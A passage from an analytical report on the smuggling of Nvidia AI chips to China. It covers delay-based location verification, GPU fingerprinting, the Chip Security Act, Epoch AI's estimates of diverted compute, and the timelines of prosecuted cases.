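Delays make the limit looser. Cables do not run in straight lines, routers queue messages, and the chip needs time to sign. If a carrier sent the message to a nearby data centre through Singapore, the route would be at least 600 km each way, so the answer would take at least 6 milliseconds and the limit would grow to at least 600 km. Another 25 milliseconds of congestion would push the limit past 3,000 km, and the test would be inconclusive even though the chip had never moved.

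None of these delays can make a chip that hasn't been tampered with look closer than it is. Because queuing delays vary between attempts over the same length of cable, the checker can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest answer. But a slow answer does not prove diversion. To show that a chip is in Shenzhen, the checker needs a fast answer to a landmark near Shenzhen. For example, an answer to a Hong Kong landmark within 2 milliseconds would put the chip within 200 km of Hong Kong, which would rule out Malaysia.

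The time a chip takes to sign also raises the limit, by 1,000 km if signing takes 10 milliseconds. The checker can correct for this by subtracting only the shortest time in which the hardware could possibly sign. If it subtracted 10 milliseconds and the chip could sign in 2, the limit would be up to 800 km too small.

The factor of 100 also assumes ordinary fibre. Radio signals cover nearly 300 km in a millisecond, so a cautious checker would use 150*t*. A 4-millisecond answer would then put the chip within 600 km of Kuala Lumpur, still far from China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so by this rule a landmark there would need an answer in under a millisecond to rule out China.

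*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining several landmarks to estimate a position, or using past measurements to calculate which location best fits the delays. The second method can be more precise on a slow network, but it gives only a likely location, whereas the 100*t* rule excludes places outright.

The calculation holds only if the right chip is responding and the landmark has not been compromised. Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could distort the timing through the network, or that an adversary could take over a landmark. Someone holding the chip might also extract its key and use it to respond from a different machine near the landmark. Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method as highly effective and cheap. Developing the software would cost under $1 million, and running the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million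 and $12.5 million a year, the upper figure being what Indosat paid for four of its 32 GB200 racks.

### What the trials found

A rudimentary version of the delay check has already worked on H100s, according to Avellar and Grunewald. In another test, researchers timed signals from 169 public measurement points to locate a server with B200 chips. The timings ruled out all 11 decoy sites and placed the server within 44 km of the data centre its operator had named, which is accurate enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Singapore.

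*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) addresses the problem of stolen keys by identifying a chip from small physical differences that affect how it runs a calculation. Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud marketplace and ran their test ten times on each chip with each of two starting values, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Results from the same chip generally resembled each other more than results from different chips, although one chip's results occasionally varied widely. With adjustments, the method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

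Twenty-four chips form only 276 pairs that a test could confuse, while 10,000 chips at one site would form about 50 million. Confirming a chip's claimed identity is easier than identifying it among thousands, because the checker compares it with a single stored fingerprint, but someone has to record that fingerprint before the chip leaves a trusted party's control. The owners of the rented machines also had no reason to defeat the tests, whereas a smuggler would.

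### Trackers in the packaging

Reuters reported in August 2025, citing people with direct knowledge, that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to go to China. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. Resellers had learned to look for them.

Officials can put a tracker in a crate without the chip maker's help, so such trackers do not contradict Nvidia's statement that its chips have no hardware tracking.

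A tracker can follow a chip in transit, when the chip is switched off and cannot report its location. But officials need a reason to choose that shipment and access to the goods before they leave. A tracker attached to the packaging can also be separated from the chips. In the Super Micro case, a logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before sending them to China, so a tracker in the original carton might have stayed in Southeast Asia. As far as public accounts show, no tracker first exposed any of the schemes that prosecutors have charged.

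### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored the House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location checks.

The wording that Avellar and Grunewald quote would require advanced chips for export to carry "mechanisms that implement location verification", using whatever techniques are feasible when the law takes effect, and does not specify signal delay. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes a weaker bill. It reports that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 did not force companies to fit location tracking or remote shut-off. The bill would have accepted existing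 security practices as compliance and let the Commerce Secretary waive some requirements. The Secretary would have had a year to write rules for reporting unauthorised movements and changes of end user.

The House committee on China nevertheless described the same bill as requiring Commerce to implement location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Avellar and Grunewald may be quoting the bill as introduced, before the committee amended it.

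By November the Senate had put the bill into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law. The Trump administration had discussed the bill with lawmakers but not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, became the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed to include the bill in the final package, according to unnamed people cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

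Eastland describes the version in the package as directing Commerce to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". If Commerce accepted inventory monitoring alone, Fleet Intelligence might satisfy the law without measuring distance. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence includes no such obligation.

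### The methods against the cases

The table assumes that each method had been in force when the chips were sold, and that owners had a deadline, such as 90 days after delivery, to install and connect their machines. Each column heading names who would have received the warning.

| Case | Registry with return requests (BIS) | Status software (Nvidia) | Delay check (landmark operator, then BIS) | Shipment tracker (US investigators) |
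|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston: 60 H100 baseboards sold as a domestic order | Yes, once Hao Global failed to return a board | No; the requirement covers foreign neoclouds | Only if American buyers had to take part | On the way to Hong Kong, if agents already suspected the buyer |
| Tampa: 400 A100s (alleged) | Yes, once Janford failed to return a chip | No; it does not support the A100 | Doubtful on so old a model | On the way to China, with prior suspicion |
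| Earthmade: 27 H100 servers (alleged) | Yes, after a request to the Malaysian importer | At the deadline, as missing machines | At the deadline, as no answer | When the servers left Malaysia, by March 2024 |
| Super Micro: servers sold to Company-1 (alleged) | Yes, possibly before the August 2025 audit | At the deadline; replicas cannot report | At the deadline; replicas cannot answer | During the onward journey, unless lost in repacking |
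| Keelung: 74 B300 servers (alleged) | Yes, after a request to the declared buyer | At the deadline, if the buyer had to enrol | At the deadline | From the first batch in January 2026, with prior suspicion |
| 22 Dell servers in Shanghai | Yes, from January 2025, for anyone who read the loan filing | Unlikely; it does not list the H800 by name | Only as no answer | Only if fitted before the first sale |
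| Megaspeed: 50,000 unseen chips (no diversion proved) | Yes, if any requested chip was missing | A list of idle chips, but not where they were | No answer from boxed chips, wherever they were | If boxes left the declared warehouses |
| INF Tech: 32 racks in Jakarta | No | No; the chips were where Indosat said | No; it would have confirmed Jakarta | No |

In most of these cases, the software and the delay check would have received no response, rather than a location in China. Chips can stop responding for innocent reasons, such as failure or maintenance, and new servers may stay in their boxes for months. If 2 per cent of honestly held chips were not responding at any time, that would be about four of the 216 chips that the Earthmade servers probably held. If none of the 216 responded, BIS or Nvidia would look for a common cause, such as an unfinished building or a buyer in China, and asking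 for one chip to be returned might show which it was.

The warning would also come after the chips had left. With a 90-day deadline, Nvidia would have noticed the lack of response in the Earthmade case in about May 2024, when the servers had allegedly been gone for weeks. The warning could still have stopped a second sale to the same importer. Company-1 allegedly kept buying for well over a year.

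The Houston order is the hardest case to address with export rules because it was a domestic sale. Neither Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds nor a rule that applied only on export would have made anyone check on the boards. Extending location checks to domestic buyers would close this gap, but it would also subject American universities and cloud companies to monitoring designed for smugglers. A registry with return requests would burden them less, since most owners would never receive a request.

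The INF Tech case shows the limit of all four methods. Fleet Intelligence could show that the racks in Jakarta were busy, but the readings Nvidia describes are about the machines, not the people renting them.

### Objections and replies

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that built-in controls would give hackers a way in. "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor," it wrote, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Nvidia was objecting to kill switches, which a delay check does not need. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location checks would use the attestation system already in the chips, need only a software update and add no hardware weaknesses. This addresses the concern about hidden switches better than the concern about ordinary bugs, because the updated software would have to handle messages from outside. Some operators also keep their most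 sensitive machines off the public internet.

Customers also have some reason to worry that location checks will lead to remote control of their chips. The 2024 report from IAPS suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow chips found in restricted places. A law that required location checks and expressly forbade remote shut-off would reassure customers more than a company's promises would.

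Privacy is a stronger objection to Fleet Intelligence than to the delay check. Utilisation and power readings could reveal when a company starts a large training run and how big it is, and Nvidia would hold that information about firms that compete with its other customers. Customers can check the source code to see what data leaves their servers, but not what Nvidia does with it afterwards. A delay check needs only the chip's identity and the time of its answer, so a regulator could require the delay check without Fleet Intelligence.

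Compulsory monitoring might lead foreign buyers to choose another supplier. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American reseller International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers in Malaysia get approval. He also worried that the new US rules could be "vilifying an entire region". His customers cannot easily get the chips otherwise, so their consent does not show that they are comfortable with the software.

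China has objected to tracking even in chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell there. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Compulsory location checks would give Beijing a better argument for telling companies to buy domestic chips. Nvidia has less to lose in China than it did then, since it has stopped selling licensed H200s there. But it still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland.

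Trade associations have argued that the technology is untested and needs years of study. The CAIS Action Fund points to a statement by Nvidia that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia has since told Congress that it has deployed such a tool. The associations are right that nobody has published a large trial against owners who are trying to cheat. Because the trials so far have been small, it makes sense to start with one region or one model rather than wait.

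Chips already sold are the hardest to check. Nvidia could send a software update to the H100s and H200s in Malaysia, and a neocloud that wants more chips would probably install it, but the owner of a smuggled server in Shanghai would not. Checks introduced in 2027 would therefore provide little information about chips diverted between 2023 and 2026, except where an importer now has to account for machines it no longer holds. Nvidia could begin by asking Speedmatrix's suppliers for the serial numbers of the machines they supplied and seeing which ones respond to a location check.

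## How much diversion is missed and how long detection takes

Nobody has counted all the accelerators that reached China illegally, so published totals are estimates based on known cases. In April 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate, which is between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, which Epoch AI measures by speed on 8-bit numbers. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as about two and a half.

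China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and domestic production. If smuggling added the median estimate of 660,000, smuggled chips would make up 35 per cent of China's total computing power. The share would be 19 per cent at the bottom of the range and 57 per cent at the top. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### From documented cases to a total

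Epoch AI began with a list of chips that had been diverted or were unaccounted for, according to indictments and press investigations. It left out attempts it knew had failed.

| Documented cases, 2024–25 | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's sales to Company-1 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed's unseen chips | 111,000 | 39% |
| Aperia and Li Ming in Singapore | 15,600 | 6% |
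| Three brokers described in press reports | 9,200 | 3% |
| ALX, Houston and Tampa | 3,500 | 1% |
| Two small traders | 21 | Under 0.1% |

The total is about 282,000 after rounding, which Epoch AI describes as nearly 300,000. Two cases account for 89 per cent of it, and in both it is unclear how many chips reached China. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 diverted "most" of its servers, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted. For Megaspeed, it assumes a share between none and all.

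The Singapore figures also depend on an assumed price. They match the alleged fraud totals of $250 million and $140 million divided by $25,000 a chip, and treat all the chips as H100s. At the $30,400 that Megaspeed's subsidiary agreed to pay for an H100, the same money would buy about 12,800 chips instead of 15,600, which would lower the documented total by only 1 per cent.

Epoch AI then reduces the figures to account for false or exaggerated allegations, assuming that reports are 80 per cent accurate, with a 90 per cent range of 61 to 94 per cent. It divides the result by the detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that has come to light, using a middle value of 25 per cent.

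With every input at its middle value, the documented cases come to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, made up of 106,000 for Super Micro, 55,500 for Megaspeed and 28,300 for the rest. The calculation is then

190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000.

Epoch AI instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total and repeats this many times. Its median for this part of the work was about 530,000. The simplified calculation is close enough to that figure to show how much each assumption matters when the others stay at their middle values.

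| Assumption | Value that lowers the total | Result | Value that raises the total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 190,000 | 10% | 1.5 million |
| Megaspeed chips that reached China | None | 430,000 | All 50,000 | 780,000 |
| Company-1 servers that reached China | Half | 490,000 | All | 720,000 |
| Accuracy of reports | 61% | 460,000 | 94% | 710,000 |

The detection rate changes the result eightfold, while each of the other inputs changes it less than twofold. It also has the least direct evidence. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can uncover earlier shipments. The main text gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent, but an endnote gives 10 to 60 per cent. If the upper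 limit is 60 per cent, the lowest result in the table would be about 250,000 instead of 190,000.

### Counting sellers inside China

Epoch AI also estimated the total by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips.

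The midpoints of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale because the ranges are so wide, are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, or about 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the estimate to about 144,000 for 2024.

The estimate is weakest on the volume per seller. The upper limit is 59 times the lower limit, and much of the evidence comes from what brokers told reporters. If two brokers handle the same 300 chips and each mentions the deal, the chips count twice. There was less reporting on the number of sellers in 2025, so Epoch AI widened that range to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for much larger volumes between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips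 in that period.

This method gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI gave it less weight than the 530,000 median from the documented cases, so a weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000. The published median of 660,000 is higher because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two simulations. Both have a long upper tail, so a very high draw from either raises the average more than a low draw lowers it.

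Averaging also narrowed the range. That is reasonable if the two methods make unrelated errors, but some of the same brokers appear in both sets of evidence.

Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its 90 per cent range starts at 290,000, which normally leaves about a 5 per cent chance that the total is below 290,000. "Almost certain" is too strong for a model in which Megaspeed's contribution can be zero.

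### Earlier estimates

In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggested that few chips were being smuggled but expected larger operations to follow. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for CNAS that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, started from their figure to produce an estimate for 2025.

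Epoch AI set these figures beside its own.

| Estimate | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% range for both years | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's estimate of the number of smuggled chips is 23 per cent higher than the combined earlier estimates, but its estimate of their total computing power is 47 per cent higher. Most of the gap between those two percentages comes from its assumptions about which chip models were smuggled. For 2024 it assumed that 83 per cent of the chips were H100s or H200s, against about 67 per cent in the CNAS estimate, and for 2025 it assumed far more Blackwells.

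The three estimates are not independent, because Zakaria built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and volumes largely from the CNAS work. If the CNAS estimate of a typical broker's sales is wrong, all three are wrong in the same direction.

The Information's count of 240,000 chips, published in November 2026, overlaps with Epoch AI's list. The count appears to include some chips twice. Without the duplicates, it consists of Megaspeed's imports and about 29,000 chips for Shanghai Century Litong. Epoch AI had already included the 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia did not see and left out the 86,000 that Nvidia did see.

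Only the 29,000 chips for Century Litong could add to the documented total, and some of them may have come from Aperia or another supplier already on the list. If all of them were H100s and none had been counted before, the total would rise by about 10 per cent, to 311,000. Adding them to the median estimate of 660,000 would be double-counting, because that estimate already allows for chips that had not been discovered by April 2026.

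### How much anyone has seen

If nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents are documented, they make up about 45 per cent of the median estimate of total diversion and 19 per cent of the top of the range. They are more than the bottom of the range, which is possible only because the documented total includes chips that may never have reached China.

The 45 per cent figure is therefore generous. Discounting for doubtful allegations and uncertain arrivals reduces the documented total to about 152,000, which is 23 per cent of the median and just under 10 per cent of the upper limit.

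The median estimate leaves about 508,000 H100-equivalents undetected. Epoch AI attributes 1,776 chips that reached China to the Houston scheme, so it would take about 286 schemes of that size, or fewer than five the size of Company-1, to account for them. Five more buyers as large as Company-1 would be hard to miss in server makers' customer lists. Hundreds of small schemes would be easier to miss, and they would be consistent with reporters finding many sellers who offered dozens of chips at a time.

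Small schemes are less likely to surface, so investigators have probably missed a larger share of schemes than of chips. A single detection rate for all computing power does not show this difference.

Some cases have surfaced since Epoch AI published. At the price of the 27 servers, Earthmade's alleged $300 million would have bought about 8,500 H100s. Those and all 29,000 Century Litong chips would account for about 7 per cent of the gap.

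Chinese loan filings provide a rough check on how much diversion is missed, and they don't depend on investigators having caught anyone. Of the 193 servers that Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng pledged in January 2025, reporters traced 22, or 11 per cent, to a buyer that prosecutors had charged elsewhere. The share could be higher, because nobody has disclosed who first bought the other 171. The sample comes from one network of companies, and the 22 servers held H800s that may have entered China lawfully. Still, 11 per cent is consistent with a low detection rate.

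The 50 shipments that C4ADS identified in trade records were worth $13.4 million. If the 660,000 H100-equivalents were all H100s at $30,400 each, they would cost about $20 billion, roughly 1,500 times as much. Epoch AI's count of 466,000 actual chips would cost about $14 billion at the same price, more than 1,000 times the value of the shipments.

### From shipment to charge

The delay between a shipment and its discovery depends on what counts as discovery. A seller may become suspicious long before officials act, and officials may know about a scheme for months before the public does. The table lists the first recorded date for each stage.

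| Case | First alleged shipment | First recorded suspicion | First public report | First charge | Months from shipment to charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX | October 2022 | Not disclosed | August 2025 | August 2025 | 34 |
| Earthmade | 2023 | Not disclosed | October 2026 | September 2026 | 33 to 44 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | None; first order October 2023 | January 2024, by the seller | March 2026 | March 2026 | 29 from the order |
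| Aperia | November 2023 (first alleged false statement) | By February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | 15 |
| Super Micro | 2024 | By late 2024, by its compliance staff | March 2026 | March 2026 | 15 to 26 |
| Megaspeed | No diversion proved; large imports from June 2024 | 2024, by US officials | October 2025 | None | – |
| Tampa | October 2024 | Not disclosed | November 2025 | November 2025 | 13 |
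| Houston | November 2024 | February 2025, by BIS | December 2025 | By October 2025 | 11 |
| Longjie servers | In Shanghai by January 2025 | Not disclosed | November 2026 | None | – |
| Keelung | January 2026 | March 2026 or later, by customs | By July 2026 | August 2026 | 7 |

Seven of the eight charged cases took at least 11 months from the first shipment or order to the first charge, and the ALX and Earthmade cases took nearly three years or more. The first public report came 26 months after the first recorded suspicion in the Zheng case and ten months after it in the Houston case. For Megaspeed the gap was about 13 months, counting from the BIS visit in September 2024.

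Agents can move quickly once they know where the goods are. In the New Jersey part of the Houston investigation, an undercover agent watched workers relabelling chips on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. Most of the delay in the other cases probably came before agents had a specific address, or while prosecutors were building a case.

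The schemes that began in late 2024 or after led to charges within 13 months, while those that began in 2022 and 2023 took 15 months or more. This difference could exist even if detection has not become faster, because newer schemes that take longer to discover would not be public yet. A scheme that started in January 2026 and took as long to charge as ALX would become public in November 2028.

A fairer comparison counts only charges brought within two years of a scheme's start. Of the four schemes that began in 2022 and 2023, only Aperia led to charges in that time. Of the three that began in 2024, Tampa and Houston did, and Super Micro may have. This is weak evidence of improvement, because there are few cases and nobody knows how many schemes from either period remain undetected.

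### What exposed the cases

The next table shows how each case came to light and its status in December 2026. Quantities in cases without a guilty plea are allegations.

| Case | Quantity | What exposed it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX | At least 21 shipments, tens of millions of dollars | Not disclosed; investigators compared export and company records | Two people charged |
| Earthmade | Servers worth over $300 million | Not disclosed | Owner charged |
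| Zheng, Kelly and English | 1,250 servers ordered, none shipped | Checks by the seller and Nvidia | Three people charged |
| Aperia | 917 servers resold to two customers | Anonymous tip | Five people and six companies charged |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million sent to China | Not disclosed; compliance staff had held shipments | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
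| Megaspeed | 50,000 chips not located | Official monitoring | Criminal investigation and US trade blacklist |
| Tampa | 400 A100s exported | Not disclosed | Four people charged |
| Houston | At least $160 million exported or attempted | BIS detention, then a tip | One person and his company pleaded guilty; two people await trial |
| Longjie servers | 193 servers | Reporters reading loan filings | No charges announced |
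| Keelung | 74 servers arrived, 56 stopped | Apparently a customs stop | Nine people charged |
| Kuala Lumpur airport | 102 servers in two consignments | Customs inspections | Investigation open |

The government has not disclosed how it first learned of the scheme in four of the six American prosecutions, including the largest by value, so the public record cannot show which method finds the most chips. Several cases that seem to have been uncovered by matching records may have started with a tip, and prosecutors have good reason to protect informants.

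Megaspeed is the only case that officials say they found through their own monitoring. In a joint statement reported by Outlook India, the Commerce and Justice departments said officials had spotted suspicious activity while "proactively monitoring" possible diversion. The departments were facing criticism over Megaspeed at the time, so they had an interest in presenting the discovery as their own work. They did not describe the activity, which could have been anything from unusual import volumes to a report from a bank.

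Sellers' checks stopped the Zheng orders but not Company-1's. The Chinese appliance company's order for 2,400 chips, which Epoch AI includes in its documented total, was so large that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia.

### Prosecutions that overlap and evidence a court excluded

Published totals for American prosecutions differ because they cover different sets of cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counts 14 defendants in five cases, which matches the Tampa, Houston, Super Micro, Earthmade and Zheng group cases. The joint statement counts 17 defendants in six investigations. Adding the two ALX defendants to the 14 makes 16, and Hsu's company, which also pleaded guilty, may be the seventeenth.

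The money is harder to add up. Faisal's total of $974 million for four cases, published in November 2026, appears to be the sum of four figures that measure different things:

- $510 million of servers that Company-1 allegedly diverted in a few weeks
- $300 million of servers in the Earthmade case
- $160 million of exports and attempted exports in Houston
- $3.89 million of wire transfers to the Tampa defendants

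These total $973.9 million. If those are the four cases, the two guilty pleas in the same tally are Hsu's and Sun's, and none of the Tampa defendants had pleaded guilty by the end of November.

Sun's plea may lead to more evidence in the Super Micro case. EconoTimes reports that his agreement, which it dates to 12 November, requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw is due in court on 3 May 2027.

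EconoTimes also reports that a court excluded key evidence in one of the five cases, but it does not identify the case or the evidence. The exclusion is probably separate from the most publicised ruling in Houston, which concerned what the government had to give the defence rather than what evidence could be used at trial. Judge Kenneth Hoyt had ordered prosecutors to produce internal White House communications about China policy. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that he reversed himself on 15 June 2026, in an order that also delayed the trial.

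The Houston dispute arose because President Trump had allowed sales of the H200 to China while prosecutors were pursuing people for trying to send the same chip there. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* reports that Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors might call a Commerce Department licensing officer to testify that the president's comments had not changed the policy at the time.

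Courts can also acquit someone, or exclude a document, for reasons unrelated to where the chips went. If investigators obtained a phone unlawfully, a judge might exclude messages that accurately describe a shipment. An analyst estimating the number of smuggled chips should therefore not drop a case just because the prosecution failed. She needs to know whether the court found that the shipment never happened or only that prosecutors could not prove who was responsible.

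### More smuggling or more enforcement

All six American prosecutions became public between August 2025 and October 2026, but the alleged conduct goes back to October 2022, almost to the start of the controls. The timing of the charges is therefore poor evidence that smuggling rose in 2025 and 2026.

Enforcement has grown at the same time. Congress approved an additional $44 million for BIS, and the administration requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which Gerut reports would double the export control workforce. Funding also covers new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most such investigations take years, so current ones probably won't lead to charges for several years. Many of the charges in 2028 may concern chips that moved in 2025 or 2026, when BIS had fewer staff.

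There is separate evidence that smuggling increased. Epoch AI's central estimate rises from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, although the ranges for the two years overlap heavily. Its quarterly figures for 2024 also rise, from 18 per cent of the year's total in the first quarter to 33 per cent in the last, but this is because Epoch AI assumed that smuggling followed H100 production and spread the annual total accordingly.

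Chinese buyers had a stronger reason to smuggle after April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20 and cut off their main lawful supply from Nvidia. Before then, China had lawfully imported almost $18 billion of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s. They cost about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, nearly three times the $30,400 price of an H100 abroad. This comparison is based on speed on 8-bit numbers, which understates how well the H20 runs finished models, where memory matters a great deal, but it helps explain why buyers would pay smugglers a premium.

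Seizures would be better evidence of a trend if customs services also published how many shipments they opened. Suppose officers open 200 shipments labelled as computer parts one year and find AI servers in two, then open 800 the next year and find servers in four. Seizures have doubled, but the share of opened shipments containing servers has halved. Comparing these shares works only if officers choose shipments the same way each year, and a single good tip can change the result.
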